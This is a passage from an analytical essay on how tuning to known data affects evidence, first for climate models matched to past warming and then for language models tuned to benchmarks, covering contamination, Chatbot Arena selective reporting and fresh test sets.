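Lewis combined the two tests and found that only five of the 30 models were both in the weak-feedback group and in the better half for global warming. Their sensitivities ranged from 1.81 to 2.86 °C and averaged 2.5 °C, compared with an average of 3.7 °C for all the models. He took this as further evidence against the high sensitivities in CMIP6.

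Five models are limited evidence for that conclusion, and one of them is a version of the Max Planck Institute's model, whose low sensitivity is a result of tuning. Lewis also chose the five from a group that Wang and colleagues had defined by its weak cloud feedback. Cloud feedback is closely linked to sensitivity (r² = 0.69), so any five models from this group would probably have had low sensitivities.

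The hemispheric contrast mainly tests the strength of aerosol cooling. A sensitive model with weak aerosol effects could reproduce the contrast but would tend to warm too much globally, so using both tests is more informative than using either alone. The contrast also depends on how the oceans carry heat between the hemispheres and on where the cloud feedback acts. In the strong-feedback models, most of the additional feedback is in the Southern Hemisphere, so aerosols may not be the only reason for their error.

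### Using the shape of the warming

Winton and colleagues also compared CM4.0 with the observed past. Its historical simulations agree with the observed warming and heat uptake, and its total forcing is in the middle of the accepted range. A researcher who made only these three usual checks would have little reason to doubt the model's response to greenhouse gases.

The team then looked at how the warming developed over time, using a simplified form of the methods for separating human and natural causes of climate change. Greenhouse gases and aerosols grew at different rates, so their effects on temperature followed different patterns over time. Winton and colleagues concluded that CM4.0 most likely responds too strongly to greenhouse gases. An equally excessive response to aerosols and land-use changes hid this until recent decades, when the model warmed too much.

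The team found this compensation within a single model, without comparing that model with any other. The conclusion is less certain than the match it undermines, because it depends on separating responses that overlap in time. The team also did not identify which feedbacks were responsible, leaving that for later work.

CM4.0 shows another way past warming can mislead. Winton and colleagues estimated the model's sensitivity from its own simulated past warming, forcing and heat uptake, and got a result well below its true value. Even when carbon dioxide has doubled in a steady rise, the same calculation gives only 3.2 °C, compared with 5.0 °C from the long simulation.

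This happens because, in CM4.0, a watt of heat flowing into the ocean cools the surface 1.7 times as much as a watt of carbon dioxide forcing warms it. Surface warming stays low while the ocean is absorbing a lot of heat, then speeds up as the uptake weakens relative to the forcing. As carbon dioxide rises from about 1.4 to 4 times its pre-industrial level, the model's warming per watt of forcing grows by 47 per cent. Even a model with the right past warming, forcing and heat uptake could therefore warm much more in future than a simple extrapolation suggests.

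### Recent decades and ancient climates

The period since about 1980 offers a cleaner test. Global emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main source of cooling aerosols, changed little while greenhouse gases kept rising, so differences in aerosol cooling affect the trend over these years less than they affect warming over the whole century. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the CMIP6 models that best capture changes between 1980 and 2014 tend to project less warming for the twenty-first century. This agrees with the hemispheric test, but the period is short, and the Pacific variability that Liang and colleagues describe may bias the result towards low projections.

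Comparisons with climates of the distant past avoid the aerosol problem more completely, because there was no industrial pollution to offset a strong response to carbon dioxide. A model that is too sensitive should therefore produce clearly wrong temperatures. Lewis cites 2020 work by Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner, which found that evidence from ancient climates did not support a CMIP6 model's high sensitivity. However, researchers must reconstruct those temperatures from indirect evidence, and feedbacks may have had different strengths when ice sheets and oceans were unlike today's. A large mismatch is still a good reason to distrust a model's sensitivity, although a rough match cannot establish the correct value for today's climate.

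## Is agreement on a tuned quantity evidence for anything?

A model that reproduces the observed warming has passed an easier test if its builders already knew how much the world had warmed. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the match still counts in the model's favour, and about what agreement among many such models adds. Climate scientists argued over both points in 2007 and 2008, after the IPCC published a graph of simulated and observed temperatures.

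### A band that looked too narrow

In *Quantifying climate change*, Schwartz, Charlson and Rodhe (2007) examined a graph of 58 simulations of the past century from 14 models, drawn as a band around the observed temperatures. They compared the width of this band with the uncertainty in the forcing. The simulated warming ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 °C, a factor of two, while the IPCC's estimate of human forcing ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 watts per square metre, a factor of four.

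In any one model, warming is roughly proportional to forcing. With the average model's figures in the warming formula, a forcing of 0.6 gives about 0.3 °C and a forcing of 2.4 gives 1.2 °C. Differences between the models should have made the band of simulated warming wider than this range. Because the band was narrower, Schwartz and his co-authors concluded that the simulations had left out part of the range of possible forcings or had paired high sensitivities with low forcings, the pattern that Kiehl reported the same year.

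Schwartz and colleagues wrote that in either case the graph gave "a false sense of the certainty that has been achieved". They wanted modellers to test their models over the full range of forcings, and to run all the models with one common forcing history so that differences in response would be visible. Neither exercise would identify the right model. That would require reducing the uncertainty in the forcing itself, which they expected to be much harder.

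### Knutti's reply

Knutti accepted that the correlation existed, but he thought it neither surprising nor a problem that modellers' knowledge of the observed warming influences their models, consciously or not. He proposed treating simulated warming like simulated sea ice, which modellers compare with observations as they work, rather than as a prediction they check once the model is finished. The models are then conditional on the observed warming, meaning that they show what the future might hold given what happened in the past.

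Researchers who use simple climate models openly discard the combinations of sensitivity and aerosol forcing that fail to reproduce the observed warming, and scientists accept the resulting correlation between sensitivity and forcing as a normal part of the method. Knutti asked why the same correlation should be a problem in full-scale models. In his view, the narrow range of simulated past temperatures does not show false certainty, because scientists know those temperatures far better than they know the forcing.

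This is a good answer about the past, but it doesn't settle how far to trust the spread of the projections. A researcher using a simple model chooses the starting ranges and can run thousands of combinations, whereas CMIP3 contains whatever models the various groups built. Knutti acknowledged that these models share biases, differ in quality and probably cover too little of the uncertainty. He also acknowledged that nobody knows what range of possibilities the groups started from. He therefore warned against reading the spread of the models directly as a probability, and he agreed with his critics that the match with past warming is not an independent test.

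### Which projections depend on the compensation

Compensation mainly makes models agree about the past and the next few decades. In Knutti's experiment with a simplified climate model, the correlation between sensitivity and forcing made little difference by 2100 under a scenario with growing greenhouse gas emissions. He concluded that removing the correlation would not widen long-range projections beyond the uncertainty scientists already accepted.

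An error that all the models share could be more serious. When Knutti added 0.5 watts per square metre of cooling for the cloud effects that most CMIP3 models left out, he had to raise the average sensitivity by at least 2 °C to match past warming again. The warming formula shows why the increase is so large. Suppose the ocean takes up 0.7 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. A planet with a sensitivity of 3.2 °C sheds about another 1.16 to space, for a total of 1.86. If the forcing drops from 1.8 watts per square metre, the average in Knutti's runs, to 1.3, the total must drop to 1.34 to give the same warming. The ocean still takes up 0.7, so the heat shed to space must fall to 0.64, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 5.8 °C.

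Knutti wrote that if the missing aerosol effects were this large, the agreement with past warming "would be partly spurious". He thought they were more likely to be small, because he could find little else to make up the difference, with the possible exception of warming from soot. Revisions to ocean heat uptake would probably amount to no more than a few tenths of a watt, natural variability in global temperature seemed small, and scientists had recently lowered their estimates of long-term solar forcing.

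Knutti's argument is reasonable, but it uses the observed warming to estimate the aerosol effect. Anyone who accepts that estimate can't cite the models' match with the same warming as a separate check on their aerosols. He also warned that future models with more detailed aerosol effects might fail to match the past. Many CMIP6 models later did fail, though not only because of their aerosols.

### The argument against using data twice

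Charlson and Rodhe had already objected to circular reasoning in climate modelling in 2000, when they and a colleague wrote that simulations should generally include only forcings that scientists have quantified from basic physics and chemistry. The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reply that a ban on tuning would stop scientists from improving a model in response to observations, which is normal practice in every science.

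Many climate scientists hold a milder view, which permits tuning but requires other data for testing. Steele and Werndl quote the IPCC's 2007 chapter on model evaluation, according to which agreement with a tuned quantity "cannot be used to build confidence in that model". The reasoning behind this rule has four steps:

1. An observation supports a model only if the model might have failed to match it.
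2. Once people have tuned a model to an observation, the model can't fail to match it.
3. The observation therefore gives the tuned model no support.
4. If many groups tune their models to the same observation, the agreement of those models on it gives none of them any support.

The second step is often false. In one of Beven's hydrological examples, no parameter setting passed all the tests. A model that matches its target when it could have failed has passed some kind of test. How strong that evidence is depends on how easily the model could have matched.

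Steele and Werndl analyze this question using Bayesian probability, in which evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. They distinguish a base model, a set of equations with some values left open, from its instances, which specify those values. Tuning compares the instances. If one fits the data better, the data support it over the others, and few people would object to using data this way.

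Whether the same data can also support one base model over another is more controversial. The probability of the evidence $E$ under a base model $M$ is an average over its instances $M_i$, each weighted by how plausible it was before anyone looked at the evidence:

$$\Pr(E\mid M)=\sum_i \Pr(E\mid M_i)\,\Pr(M_i\mid M)$$

The table applies this to three imaginary base models, each with five equally plausible aerosol settings. The observed warming is 0.7 °C, and a setting matches if its simulated warming is within 0.1 °C of that.

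| Base model | Warming at each aerosol setting (°C) | Settings that match |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | 1 of 5 |
| Rigid | 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 | 5 of 5 |
| Too warm | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 0 of 5 |

After tuning, the flexible and rigid models both give exactly 0.7 °C, so their simulations look equally good, but the observation can still favor one base model over the other. If every matching setting makes the observation equally probable, and the other settings rule it out, then the observation is five times as probable under the rigid model and supports it over the flexible one by that factor. No setting of the third model matches the observation. The same observation is used both to set the parameters and to compare the base models, which is the double use that Steele and Werndl defend.

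Evidence can also favour a base model because the settings it needs are more plausible. The earlier pair of imaginary models, with sensitivities of 2 and 4.5 °C, needed aerosol forcings of −0.6 and −1.3 watts per square metre to match past warming. Suppose that studies of the particles themselves put the forcing at −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.35. A bell curve then makes −0.6 about seven times as plausible as −1.3, so past warming favours the less sensitive model by at least that much. If the particle studies gave −0.95, halfway between the two, this preference would nearly vanish. Past warming can therefore help decide between the sensitivities only to the extent that scientists know the aerosol forcing from other evidence.

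The philosopher John Worrall defends a version of the rule against double use. He holds that when scientists use data to build a specific theory within a framework they already accept, the data can strongly support that theory but give the framework no support. When the same data seem to support both, he says, some of them have fixed the free parameters and the rest have tested the framework. Steele and Werndl answer that dividing the data this way discards information about the parameters, because all the data help to determine them.

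In 2002, Harvey and Kaufmann compared simple climate models that included only human influences with others that also included natural ones. They varied the aerosol forcing between 0 and −3 watts per square metre and the climate sensitivity between 1 and 5 °C, and judged the fit against global and hemispheric temperatures. All the best-fitting versions included natural influences. The same temperatures both supported including natural influences and narrowed the aerosol forcing to between 0 and −1.5 watts per square metre.

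Tuning doesn't always give a reason to prefer one model over another. Steele and Werndl also compare two simple models that Knutti and others published in 2002 and 2003, which differed in their ocean set-ups and in how they handled carbon dioxide emissions. Both matched past surface and ocean warming with the same range of aerosol forcing, so the data didn't favor either.

Bayesian reasoning forbids counting the same piece of evidence twice. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who finds an expensive earring at a murder scene and names a rich visitor as the most likely culprit. If the detective then cites the earring as a further reason to suspect her, the case against her looks stronger than it is. A modelling group makes the same mistake if it prefers the rigid model because of its fit to past warming and later presents that fit as new support. The odds of five to one would then wrongly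 become 25 to one. The group can avoid this by testing the model against different data, but counting the original data only once is enough.

### Why a prediction can count for more

The philosopher Mathias Frisch rejects both the rule against double use and Steele and Werndl's view that tuning is simply a form of hypothesis testing. His *Model Tuning and Predictivism* (Frisch 2014) defends weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction can support a model more than agreement with data the model was tuned to match. He thinks climate model tuning is one of the cases where prediction gives more support.

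A model's match with observations is weaker evidence that the model is good if it was tuned to them. Frisch (2014) gives a reason in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*. Some of a model's good features are "epistemically opaque", meaning hard to detect by inspecting the model, but a successful prediction can be evidence that the model has them. Suppose that half the models in a field represent clouds well and the other half contain hidden errors. Without tuning, 80 per cent of the good models and 20 per cent of the flawed ones match past warming. A match then raises the chance that a model is good from 50 to 80 per cent. Suppose instead that all the groups tune to past warming, and that 95 per cent of the good models and 85 per cent of the flawed ones then match. A match now raises the chance only to about 53 per cent.

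This example uses the same probability rules as Steele and Werndl's analysis, so the two views are largely compatible. Someone who could see the simulated warming for every possible setting, as in the table of three base models, would not need to know whether the developers had looked at the observations. But nobody has run a real climate model with more than a small fraction of its possible settings. Knowing that a group kept the warming record out of its tuning is then useful, because the match is less likely to result from flexibility that outsiders can't see.

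Few groups, however, can claim to know nothing about the observed warming, and even a genuine prediction may not test a model's sensitivity. A forecast for the next 20 years is a genuine prediction, but near-term warming usually depends little on how a model balances sensitivity against aerosol cooling to match past warming. Two models with very different sensitivities could therefore both forecast it correctly.

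The same limit applies to cross-validation, in which researchers hold back part of the data, tune the model on the rest and test it on the part they held back. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, find that this method supports part of the intuition against double use. It is good at catching models that have fitted accidental details of the tuning data. But if the errors in sensitivity and aerosol forcing cancel equally well in both parts of the record, the model will pass despite them. Steele and Werndl (2018) later call the general rule against double use too crude in *Model-selection theory*.

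### What a tuned match can support

Someone who cites a match with past warming may be claiming that known causes can explain the warming, that one model is better than another, or that a projection is right. The match supports these claims to very different degrees.

Such agreement is fairly good evidence that known causes can explain the warming. Models could have failed to reproduce it, and they do fail when they include only natural influences. Knutti notes that these influences do not reproduce the observed pattern of warming even when researchers inflate the simulated response to them. One model that matches the warming with human influences included is enough to show that a consistent explanation exists. More matching models add some reassurance that the result doesn't come from a peculiarity of one group's program, but they don't each count as a separate confirmation. A consistent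 explanation may still be wrong, as Knutti says of a model that replicates only global temperature.

The match is weaker evidence that one model is better than another. If both models match after tuning, comparing them requires knowing how many of each model's settings would have matched and how plausible those settings were. CMIP doesn't collect the versions that groups reject, so outside researchers usually lack this information. If only one model matches, the other's failure is informative, at least when both groups tried equally hard.

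Supporting a projection also requires a link between past and future. Steele and Werndl point out that past data can't favour one forecast over another if each forecast is equally compatible with every possible past. Climate scientists disagree about how closely past and future climate are connected. David Stainforth and his colleagues argued in 2007 that future climate will be a state nobody has experienced, and that modellers can neither tune a model to that state nor confirm that a model is useful for it. Other scientists, including Knutti, treat past warming as relevant to future warming. The contrast between near-term and eventual warming suggests that the strength of the connection depends on the quantity being projected.

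Even relevant data may leave scientists unable to say how confident they should be in a model. They can compare two known models using only the probability of the evidence under each. But to judge whether a model deserves more confidence overall, they also need the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis that all the known models are wrong. Steele and Werndl call this hypothesis the catch-all, and assigning it a probability is hard because nobody has specified what would be true instead.

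Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, concluded that the arguments she examined did not establish any of three claims about cases where all of today's models agree on a hypothesis about future climate. The claims were that the hypothesis is likely to be true, that scientists have reason to be significantly more confident in it, and that their evidence is more secure, meaning less exposed to a mistake in any single assumption.

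The first inference would work if scientists had good reason to think at least one of the models was right about the hypothesis. Since all the models agree, the hypothesis must be true if any one of them is right about it. A match with past warming is not enough reason by itself, because models can all match it and still leave out the same process.

Agreement among models justifies greater confidence in a hypothesis if the models would be unlikely to agree on it were it false. Suppose that ten models project that a region will become drier, and that each had an even chance of projecting this if it were false. The chance of all ten making this mistake is about one in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in two if they all use the same flawed rule for rain. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) found that climate modellers often cited agreement as a source of confidence, although the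 field had not evaluated how independent its models were.

Parker's conclusion about what agreement can establish doesn't imply that the projections are wrong. Physical reasoning, or observations the developers did not use, may still support them. Dethier (2024), in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, suggests that the problem lies with agreement rather than the models, so other ways of using the models should be more informative and reliable. Research on the causes of past warming already uses them in another way.

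### Attribution by pattern

Attribution is the work of finding out which causes produced an observed change. The scaling of simulated responses, mentioned earlier, can be written as a sum:

$$y = \beta_G x_G + \beta_A x_A + \beta_N x_N + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the observed pattern of temperature change across regions and decades. The terms $x_G$, $x_A$ and $x_N$ are the simulated patterns for greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural influences, and $\varepsilon$ is natural variability. Each $\beta$ is a scaling factor that the researchers estimate from the observations.

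The next table shows how this exposes compensation on an imaginary planet with no natural influences or variability. Greenhouse gases warm both hemispheres equally, and aerosols cool the north three times as much as the south. All figures are in degrees Celsius.

| | North | South | Global average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, greenhouse gases alone | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Simulated, aerosols alone | −1.35 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
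| Simulated, both together | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Observed | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The model matches the global average exactly, but it responds too strongly to both greenhouse gases and aerosols. A researcher who looked only at the average would have no reason to change either response. Matching the observed warming in both hemispheres requires multiplying the greenhouse response by 0.625 and the aerosol response by one third. Greenhouse gases then account for 1.0 °C of warming in each hemisphere, and aerosols account for 0.45 °C of cooling in the north and 0.15 °C in the south.

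The case for human influence still holds because Kiehl's finding is about the size of the simulated responses, and attribution studies estimate that size from observations. Knutti cites the IPCC's 2007 conclusion, based on patterns in space and time, that people had very likely (with a probability above 90 per cent) caused most of the surface warming of the previous fifty years.

Attribution depends on the simulated patterns being roughly right and sufficiently different. If greenhouse gases and aerosols produced the same pattern with opposite signs, researchers could estimate their combined effect but not separate them. In practice the patterns partly overlap, so the total human contribution is more certain than the greenhouse and aerosol shares. Researchers also need to know how much temperatures vary naturally, which they estimate partly from models. Some studies don't use simulated patterns.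 Parker (2018), in *Notes to Climate Science*, mentions attribution methods that apply time-series statistics to the observations.

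## How do benchmarks become targets for language models?

Language-model developers have many benchmarks to choose from, unlike climate modellers trying to match the same century of past warming, but they have tended to compete on a few well-known ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini and Llama 3 all prominently reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, when they released the models.

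A benchmark can become a tuning target by accident, when its questions appear in web text used for training. Developers can also tune to it deliberately, and much of that is ordinary engineering. A developer who wants a model to be good at arithmetic will train it on arithmetic and then give it an arithmetic test.

### Test questions in the training text

Language models learn from web text, which includes public benchmarks. Developers therefore search their training data for test questions and remove the ones they find. They can search a small dataset thoroughly. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning.

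The text used to train a whole model is far larger, and the usual filters look for matching strings, such as 50 identical characters in a row. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) checked how much gets past these filters. They searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3, including all the material from the later stages of training and 1 per cent of the much larger collection from the earlier stage.

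The search found at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the training data. (Olmo's developers have since corrected this.) It also found many training items that posed the same problem as a test question in different words, so that learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single filter the team tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates.

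A language model did most of the judging, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of the pairs that people had marked as different problems. With 100 candidates per test question, an error rate that high could produce at least one false duplicate for nearly every question. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, so the figures of 76 and 100 per cent depend on how well that second check worked. But the first model also missed many real duplicates, and they did not search most of the earlier training text.

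### Practice on similar questions

Training a model on duplicates of some benchmark questions can also raise its score on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, into two halves. They trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of one half and then tested it on both. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half.

They then diluted the reworded problems to 4 in every 10,000 training items, their estimate of how common such duplicates are in real training data. Scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two versions of another model, Qwen. They had found no MuSR-like problems in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows that this kind of exposure can raise scores but doesn't measure how far it raised Olmo's published score. Accuracy on a related detective benchmark stayed flat, but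 Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent there when guessing would give about 24, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without copying its questions, by adding exam-style questions to the training text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating, but they wanted to know how much of the apparent progress in language models came from it. They compared 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. For the same amount of computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

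The researchers then trained every model further on the same data and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, after which the two groups did not differ significantly.

Two further benchmarks suggest that the newer models had not simply memorised answers. ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, old and new models did equally well. When the researchers listed the same answers as options to choose from, the newer models outscored the older ones by roughly as much as on MMLU. Scoring MMLU by the probability method removed the gap between old and new models. The newer models were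 better at answering multiple-choice questions, with little sign of greater knowledge.

Giving the models equal practice also changed their ranking. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families, which come from different developers, had looked very unequal, but after the same practice their scores depended on compute in much the same way.

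The procedure resembles the common forcing history that Schwartz and his co-authors wanted for climate models. It does not prove that the newer models' lead on GSM8K was empty, because practising on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model some real mathematics. But the experiment shows that the older models could catch up with little extra training, so the original lead is a poor guide to which models had the better foundations.

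### Choosing by score

Developers also tune to benchmarks when they choose among candidate models by score, for instance to decide which web pages to train on. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which is to train one model for each option, test them all on the chosen benchmarks, rank them on each benchmark in each language, and average the ranks. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text through extensive comparisons of this kind.

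Such a comparison will tend to favor pages that happen to resemble the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that some datasets are considered high quality mainly because they contain more test-like material. They point to the dataset that won one training-data competition. Its makers had filtered web pages using a popular set of example instructions and answers as the reference.

This is tuning by selection, as in the dice example, and it leaves little trace. An outside researcher can search published training text for copied questions, but can't tell from the text which alternatives the developer rejected or why.

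### Many entries, one published score

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model, much as chess federations use game results to rate players. Because visitors can ask whatever they like, tuning a model to the leaderboard looks harder than tuning it to a fixed list of questions.

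*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that a few companies could enter several versions of a model under false names and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each rating depends partly on which requests and voters a model happens to get. If a model's true rating is $\beta$ and chance shifts each measured rating by a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of $N$ identical entries has an expected rating of

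$$\beta + c_N\,\sigma$$

When the chance errors follow a bell curve, $c_N$ is 0 for a single entry, 0.56 for two and about 2.0 for 27.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95 per cent margin, $\sigma$ is about 11, so the better of two identical copies would gain an average of 6 points from luck, and the best of 27 would gain about 21.

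A model with a 21-point lead wins only about 53 per cent of contests, but that lead can move it up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Real versions also differ from one another. Two variants of a larger model from the same team, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Part of such a difference is luck, and part may be a real fit to what Arena visitors like. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 private versions but not see their final scores, so how much Meta gained from them remains unknown.

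Taking part in the Arena also gives a company access to visitors' requests, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received less than a third. To measure how much the data helped, they trained three copies of one model on mixtures with different shares of Arena material. They compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 requests from the Arena.

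| Share of Arena material in training | Contests won against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but MMLU scores did not rise. GPT-4o, another language model, judged these contests, so human voters might have seen a smaller improvement. Several members of the team also work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Even so, the experiment is a clear case of a model improving on a target without improving on a second test.

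Selective publication also occurs outside the Arena. A model's score on an ordinary benchmark depends on the wording of the instructions, and a developer can report the score from the wording that suits its model best. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used one standard wording for every model and warned that some of the scores they measured would therefore be lower than the published ones. Published scores alone make a group of models look more uniformly good than they are. An archive of finished climate models is similarly selective because it lacks the versions that simulated the past badly.

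### What an equal score implies

Two models can get the same benchmark score by answering different questions correctly. Suppose each answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly. If they never miss the same question, at least one of them is wrong on 40 per cent of the questions, and both are right on only 60 per cent. In general, if two models answer fractions $a$ and $b$ of the questions correctly, the smallest fraction both can get right is $a + b - 1$, or zero if that number is negative.

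Models also agree by chance. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If the models have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and make independent errors, the expected share of questions they agree on is $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. The table applies both formulas to pairs of models with equal scores.

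| Score of each model | Fewest questions both get right | Agreement expected by chance | Largest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 40% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 20% |
| 98% | 96% | 96% | 4% |

When two models each score 80 per cent on a benchmark, their rate of agreement is informative. If they are both right or both wrong on 68 per cent of the questions, they have no more in common than chance would produce, while 95 per cent agreement means that they get mostly the same questions wrong. When both score 98 per cent, they must agree on at least 96 per cent of the questions, however differently they work. Because the high scores guarantee this agreement, it isn't evidence of how the models will do on other tasks. Only the few remaining errors could still show something the models share.

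A very high benchmark score is better evidence about its parts than a matching global mean temperature is, because errors in regional temperatures can cancel, as they did between the two hemispheres of the imaginary planet. A climate model can therefore match the global mean exactly and still be wrong in every region. On a benchmark, a right answer to one question can't undo a wrong answer to another, so a perfect score means that every answer matches the key.

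A benchmark score is limited evidence of how a language model will perform outside the test. In climate modelling, physics connects past warming with forcing, sensitivity and ocean heat uptake, so a researcher can work out which combinations would match the record and when they would diverge. No equation connects a model's arithmetic score with the quality of its legal advice. But benchmarks have a major practical advantage over the climate record, because anyone with enough time and money can write new questions, while nobody can rerun the twentieth century.

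### Ten years on the same photographs

The most encouraging evidence comes from programs that recognise images. By 2019, researchers had spent nearly a decade competing on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, and had chosen many of their methods by how well they scored on the same test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they again took pictures from the photo site Flickr, from about the same years, and hired workers through the same online marketplace to check the labels.

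Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old error rate, $L_S$, and the new one, $L_{S'}$, into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates a model would have on unlimited pictures of the old and new kinds. The first bracket measures how far researchers have tuned the model to the particular old pictures. The second measures how much harder the new kind of picture is. The third is due to chance and was too small to matter with 10,000 new ImageNet pictures.

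Newer models tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest should have lost the most, because their developers had the longest history of test scores to learn from. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, accuracy almost returned to its original level.

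The models' exact scores changed when they were tested on new pictures, but their ranking held. This suggests that a decade of choosing models by their scores on one test had produced models that really were better at the task.

Mania and colleagues offered a reason why heavy reuse had done little harm. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models agreed on 85 per cent of the pictures on average, whereas they would have agreed on 62 per cent if their errors had been independent. Testing a new model that gets nearly the same pictures right as an old one adds little chance of a score that is high by luck. By the standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 pictures before any score was likely to be off by more than a percentage point. Allowing for the similarity raised that number about fourfold. These figures assume that researchers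 choose all the models before seeing any scores, but Mania and colleagues showed that similarity also helps when each result guides the next attempt.

Similarity among models makes a leaderboard more trustworthy, but it also makes the models less independent. If 66 models tend to succeed and fail on the same pictures, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 66 independent models.

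Language models also lack a safeguard that image classifiers had. Traditional benchmarks came with a training set, separate from the test, that everyone trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that developers of language models now choose their own training data, which can include the test itself or a great deal of similar material.

### New arithmetic and new competition problems

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI applied the ImageNet idea to arithmetic in 2024. They hired people to write problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models, and kept 1,205 of them as a new set called GSM1k. They matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the new problem out of a group of five were right 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes,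 and 4.1 old ones.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. Even the models with the largest drops could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, fell by 6 points but solved over half of the new problems.

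Memorization is only one possible cause of such a gap. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists others. For example, the new problems may be harder in some way that nobody matched between the two sets, or models may have adapted to GSM8K's typical phrasing. The human results make a general difference in difficulty less likely, but a problem can be harder for a model without being harder for a person.

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow, and competition mathematics is even harder to imitate. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the work. A language model turns each existing problem into a template with blanks, a program that fills the blanks with suitable values, and another program that calculates the answer. The programs must reproduce the original problem's known answer before they are used to produce new versions, which require the same calculation with different numbers, names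 or wording.

The team tested 16 leading models from 2025 on four benchmarks. AIME is an American school competition whose problems are far harder than GSM8K's, and Beyond-AIME is a less widely used problem set that is at least as hard.

| Benchmark | Difficulty for these models | Circulation | Effect of new versions on average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy | Very wide | Up 0.35 points |
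| AIME 2024 | Hard | Wide | Down 14 points, from 84.5% to 70.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Hard | Wide, but for a shorter time | Down about half as much as AIME 2024 |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard | Limited | Almost none |

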